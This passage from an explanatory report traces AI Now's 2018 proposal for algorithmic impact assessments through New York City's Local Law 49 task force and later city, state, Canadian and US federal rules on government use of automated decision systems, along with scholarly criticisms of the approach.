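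One of the report's examples casts doubt on that answer. In Corpus Christi, Texas, an environmental assessment failed to predict that a planned highway would further segregate a historically Black neighborhood. If an established form of impact assessment can miss a harm that large, an agency using a new form could easily miss a subtler one. Talking to residents before writing the self-assessment, which the report also recommends, might do more good than waiting for comments on a finished document.

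### Comparison with Local Law 49

The New York City Council asked the task force for recommendations on six matters. The framework addresses most of them, to very different degrees.

| Matter in the law | April report's approach |
|---|---|
| (a) Which systems to cover | Each agency publishes its own definition, which the public can contest |
| (b) Explanations for individuals | No general right to one; agencies "might" explain how to appeal |
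| (c) Testing for disparate impact | Self-assessment before use, then study by outside researchers; no set test |
| (d) Help for people harmed | Agencies explain how they will correct harm, and the public can challenge them; no rules on compensation |
| (e) Public information | A list of existing and proposed systems, with self-assessments and plans for access |
| (f) Archiving | No specific proposal |

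The framework goes furthest on (c) and (e), because the agency must do that work before it uses a system. On (d), it also covers more people than the law does, including those harmed by ordinary coding errors.

On (b), Reisman and colleagues preferred to study groups for many systems. Their example was New York's "stop and frisk" policing, in which over 80 percent of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. An explanation of one stop would not have revealed that pattern. The argument is convincing for discrimination, but studying groups is less helpful to a Houston teacher who faces dismissal and needs to know whether someone entered the wrong test scores. The law called for a way to give someone in that position an explanation, and the framework leaves this to the agency.

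Archiving matters for both kinds of review. The authors expected researchers to need training data and past decisions, but did not require agencies to keep them or to save old versions of the software. Houston ended its contract with SAS in 2016, while its teachers were still in court over ratings from earlier years. To recheck those ratings, someone would have needed the test data and the software version that produced them.

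## What became of the proposal, and what did critics say?

Mayor de Blasio announced the task force on 16 May 2018, five days after the legal deadline and about five weeks after AI Now published the April report. The New York City Mayor's Office press release, *Mayor de Blasio Announces First-in-Nation Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Systems* (2018), lists twelve members from outside the city government. Meredith Whittaker is the only one of the report's four authors among them.

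The advocates who had written to the mayor in January got some of what they wanted. Whittaker and several others from their list joined the task force, as Richardson noted in AI Now's history. But the mayor also gave seats to the police department and the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, though the advocates had advised against it. Another seat went to Julie Samuels, who ran Tech:NYC, the trade group that had opposed publishing vendors' code.

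### What AI Now asked the task force to do

On 17 August 2018 a larger coalition wrote to the chairs with recommendations on all six matters in the law. Rashida Richardson, who had moved from the New York Civil Liberties Union to AI Now, signed for the institute. The letter, *New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2018), cites the April report and recommends that agencies perform an AIA, "preferably before acquiring or building" a system. The word "preferably" made this demand softer than the April report's.

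The AIA is a single bullet point in the letter, and much of the rest fills gaps in the April report. Agencies would have 20 days to explain a decision to someone who asked, or five business days if the decision concerned an urgent matter such as public benefits. People harmed by discriminatory systems could sue. Agencies would archive a record of changes to the software, and a permanent independent body would enforce the rules.

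The letter also offered a sample test for disparate impact. If a system selected or affected a protected group at a rate that "varies by four-fifths or more", the agency could use it only after explaining publicly why it was necessary and why no less discriminatory alternative existed. The signers probably had in mind a rule of thumb from American employment law, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If a program accepted 50 percent of one group's applicants and 35 percent of another's, the ratio would be 0.7 and the program would fail. Read literally, though, the letter's wording could require a gap of 80 percent, so almost any system would pass. The requirement to address alternatives improved on the April report, which had left them out.

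An appendix listed more than 127 people and organizations the task force could consult. According to Richardson, the chairs thanked the coalition but never followed up.

By early 2019 the coalition was mostly worried about whether the public would have any say. The task force's website, which opened in November 2018, at first had only a description and a contact form. In a letter dated 1 March, AI Now Institute's *New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2019), the signers asked the task force to start involving the public quickly, but did not insist on any one method. They pointed out that Vermont's AI task force, created five months after New York's, was already broadcasting hearings and posting its minutes. Jason Schultz signed for his technology law clinic at New York University, and Richardson for AI Now. Later that month the task force announced two public forums.

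Richardson spoke at the second one, and AI Now followed up in June with written comments, which it later published in its *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). AI Now did not request AIAs by name in these comments, but it urged the task force to adopt the August recommendations. It also gave local examples, including a school-matching error that sent false rejections to 144 students who had won places at a sought-after high school. Students could appeal an assignment for reasons such as medical hardship, but they could not challenge a mistake by the system. AI Now wanted the task force to immediately recommend a fix for that appeals process, without waiting for a general policy.

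### The dispute over access to city systems

The task force spent much of its first year trying to agree on a definition of an automated decision system. Members from outside government kept asking to see systems that the city used. On 4 April 2019 the chairs told the City Council that the task force had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any city systems. They also said the city did not plan to compile a list of its systems, even for the task force. At the same hearing, a member from outside government testified that the city was reluctant to share information about its systems, and asked the Council to help the task force get it. A week later AI Now published its own chart of known systems, drawn from news reports and public documents.

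The disagreement came up again at the first public forum, on 30 April. When people in the audience asked whether the final report would include real examples, members from outside government described the dispute over access. The chairs ended the public comments half an hour early without explaining why.

The city had reasons for caution. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reported that some members worried about privacy, security and vendors' proprietary information, and thought the law's definition was too broad to show which tools it covered. The city eventually set up a legal review process, and members examined four example systems, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments, but the task force's final report does not name them.

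Powles had predicted this kind of trouble in 2017, because the law gave the task force no power to demand information. The episode supports AI Now's view that disclosure has to come first. But it also raises some doubt about the framework's opening step, in which an agency publishes a definition, because 20 people, many of them experts, could not agree on one in 18 months.

### The final report of November 2019

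De Blasio released the task force's report on 19 November 2019. The members had collected more than 400 recommendations but included only those everyone could accept, and they acknowledged that this sometimes meant choosing more general wording. Their main proposal was a central office to write guidelines, help agencies and decide which systems deserved the most attention.

The report does not adopt the AIA. The nearest thing to it is a recommendation for "an internal City process" to assess systems for disproportionate impact. Agencies would check, at a minimum, whether outcomes and error rates differed between groups. That is more specific than the April report, which set no test. In most other respects the process is weaker:

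- It would start with the systems that the agencies ranked as the highest priority.
- Agencies would invite comments from affected communities and outside experts only where this was "legally permissible and operationally feasible".
- Agencies could bring in outside experts to carry out part of an assessment, but researchers would have no continuing access of their own.
- The public could send questions and complaints, but the task force proposed no new right to take an inadequate assessment to court.

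Some members had wanted the central office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report left those powers out. It also put off the question of archiving, because members could not settle which parts of a system an agency should keep or for how long.

On the day de Blasio released the report, he signed an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. The New York City Mayor's Office said the officer would develop guidelines and best practices for agencies. The following month, MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reported that the city was defending itself against public criticism from a member of the task force.

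AI Now published its account, edited by Richardson, on 4 December. No one who wrote the April report contributed to it, although Whittaker endorsed it. AI Now was hardly neutral, since its co-founder sat on the task force it had lobbied. But the task force's own report confirms the most important facts, including the failure to agree on a definition and the small number of systems reviewed. The two accounts differ more on public involvement. The task force praised its "robust public engagement plan", while Richardson wrote that the task force's website never gave details of the community meetings it held that summer.

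AI Now also asked for more than it had in April 2018. If a system caused harm or had a disparate impact, the agency would have to stop using it at once, provided a comparable manual process existed. If stopping would do more harm, the agency would have to announce a redesign and involve the affected community within 90 days.

### What New York City requires now

A week after the task force reported, Council Member Peter Koo introduced a bill to make agencies report each year on their automated systems. Hidalgo (2020), in *Oversight hearing of Local Law 49 of 2018 (Open Algorithms Law)*, urged the Council to use AI Now's definition, which covers any software or process that aims to "automate, aid, or replace human decision-making". The bill became Local Law 35 with a narrower definition. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, it covers tools derived from machine learning, predictive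 analytics or similar methods of data analysis. A simple points formula in a spreadsheet, like the gang scorecard in New Orleans, might not be covered.

The city published its fourth annual report under this law in March 2026. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *LL35* (2026) reports that a record number of agencies disclosed a record number of tools. New Yorkers can therefore learn much more about these tools than they could in 2017. But an annual report covers tools that agencies have already used, so New Yorkers read it too late to comment on whether to adopt them.

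The Council tried to go further on 25 November 2025, when it unanimously passed three bills, together called the GUARD Act. City & State (2025) counted this as at least the city's third attempt in six years to regulate its own algorithms. According to New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025), one bill creates an independent office to audit agencies' tools and investigate complaints. Another sets citywide standards on matters such as fairness testing, and the third requires the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed before deployment.

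This bill is the closest New York City has come to the AIA. The summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) includes assessments before use and a website where the public can comment on a specific tool. However, the central office would do the assessing, and the summary mentions neither a comment period before the agency decides nor access for outside researchers. The bill's legal status is unclear. In March 2026, intro.nyc still listed it as waiting for the mayor to act, long after the 30-day limit had passed, so the listing may have been out of date.

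City officials had opposed the office. Alex Foard told the Council in October 2024 that the bill might "unintentionally dismantle" a risk assessment process the city was already developing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024). Foard also thought the office would take over some of the city human rights commission's work. Duplication is a reasonable concern, but a process the administration designs for itself can't replace outside scrutiny.

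### What New York State requires now

New York State has twice enacted a requirement for impact assessments and repealed it within about two months each time. Its governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it early the next year, and both repeals came in amendments of this kind.

The first law was the LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. According to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, the act originally required state agencies to have people review certain automated decisions and to send impact assessments to the governor and legislature. It also protected state workers from losing their jobs to AI. Hochul signed an amendment on 14 February 2025. The amendment's title, as listed on the bill tracker BillTrack50, includes the repeal of the sections on impact assessments. The state kept an inventory of AI systems and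 a duty to disclose automated tools used in employment decisions.

The legislature tried again that year. According to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025), the new bill required agencies to conduct impact assessments and disclose their automated decision-making tools. Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025. An amending bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) repealed the whole new article on automated decisions. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the amendment as signed on 13 February.

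The surviving provisions are mostly about employment. Local governments, school districts and public universities have to list their automated employment tools online, but only "to the extent feasible". CSEA, the public employees' union, left out that qualification in its summary in *Legislative Victory* (2026), telling members that employers "must disclose" such tools. The law also stops these employers from using AI to displace workers. In its timeline of the law, Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* concluded that legislators had repeatedly cut the provisions on governance while extending the protections for workers. Unions had an obvious reason to defend the worker protections, while people who might one day receive a bad automated decision are much harder to organize.

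### Canada and the US government

Canada and the US federal government have also adopted impact assessments, but the shared name does not prove that either got the idea from AI Now. Under a directive that took effect in April 2019, Canadian federal departments answer a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels, and they publish the result. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as review by experts. The directive requires departments to give individuals explanations and ways to contest a decision, which AI Now's April 2018 report left largely to agencies. The directive does not include the report's public comment period or continuing access for outside researchers.

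In April 2025, the U.S. Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect matters such as people's rights or safety. Agencies must also test and monitor these systems, though senior officials can waive the requirements.

### The main criticisms

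One common objection is that assessments delay useful systems. The task force accounted for this by including the "downsides of a delay" among its criteria for ranking systems. If software helps inspectors find dangerous buildings sooner, a long comment period can leave those buildings undetected for longer. The best reply is to match the assessment to the risk, as Selbst's shorter process was meant to do.

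Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and other researchers associated with Data & Society made a deeper criticism in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They argued that assessors construct an "impact" when they decide what to measure, and that it may miss the harm people actually suffer. For example, an assessor of Houston's teacher ratings might compare average ratings by race, find little difference, and never notice that a data-entry mistake could lead to one teacher losing a job.

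AI Now would presumably answer that the public can object to what the agency measured, and that affected communities can help choose the research questions. This is a good answer where the community is organized and the agency has to respond. But the task force found that many of the groups it most wanted to reach had more urgent concerns than algorithms, so agencies cannot assume that public comments will reveal what an assessment has missed.

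The same group of researchers also compared proposals for impact assessments in two 2021 papers, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, by Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues, and *Assembling Accountability*, by Moss and colleagues. They found that the proposals differ on who should assess a system, who should judge the assessment and what should happen afterward. New York's proposals show these differences. The April report covers all three points with a process in which the agency assesses its own system and the public can take it to an oversight body or a court. The task force would have had city officials judge the assessments, and the GUARD Act gives a new office the job of assessing systems.

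AI Now itself became more skeptical of relying on technical evaluation. In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), the institute warned that audits could strengthen the technology industry's position and distract from more direct limits on what companies may do. AI Now had already worried about box-ticking in the April report, but by 2023 it had less faith in assessment as a remedy.

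### Reisman's later work

After AI Now, Dillon Reisman studied law at New York University and worked in its Technology Law and Policy Clinic, for which Schultz had signed the March 2019 letter. Reisman joined the American Civil Liberties Union's New Jersey affiliate in 2021, according to a biography from the affiliate, on a fellowship to examine how the state government's use of automated decision systems affects residents' rights. By 2024 Reisman was a staff attorney leading the affiliate's litigation and advocacy on AI and civil rights, including due process and public benefits, facial recognition and data privacy.

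The biography does not mention impact assessments. The work on due process continues the argument about "fundamental justice" that Reisman made in 2018, but a lawsuit usually starts after a system has harmed someone. A lawsuit can also win a person the individual explanation that the April report only suggested agencies might provide.
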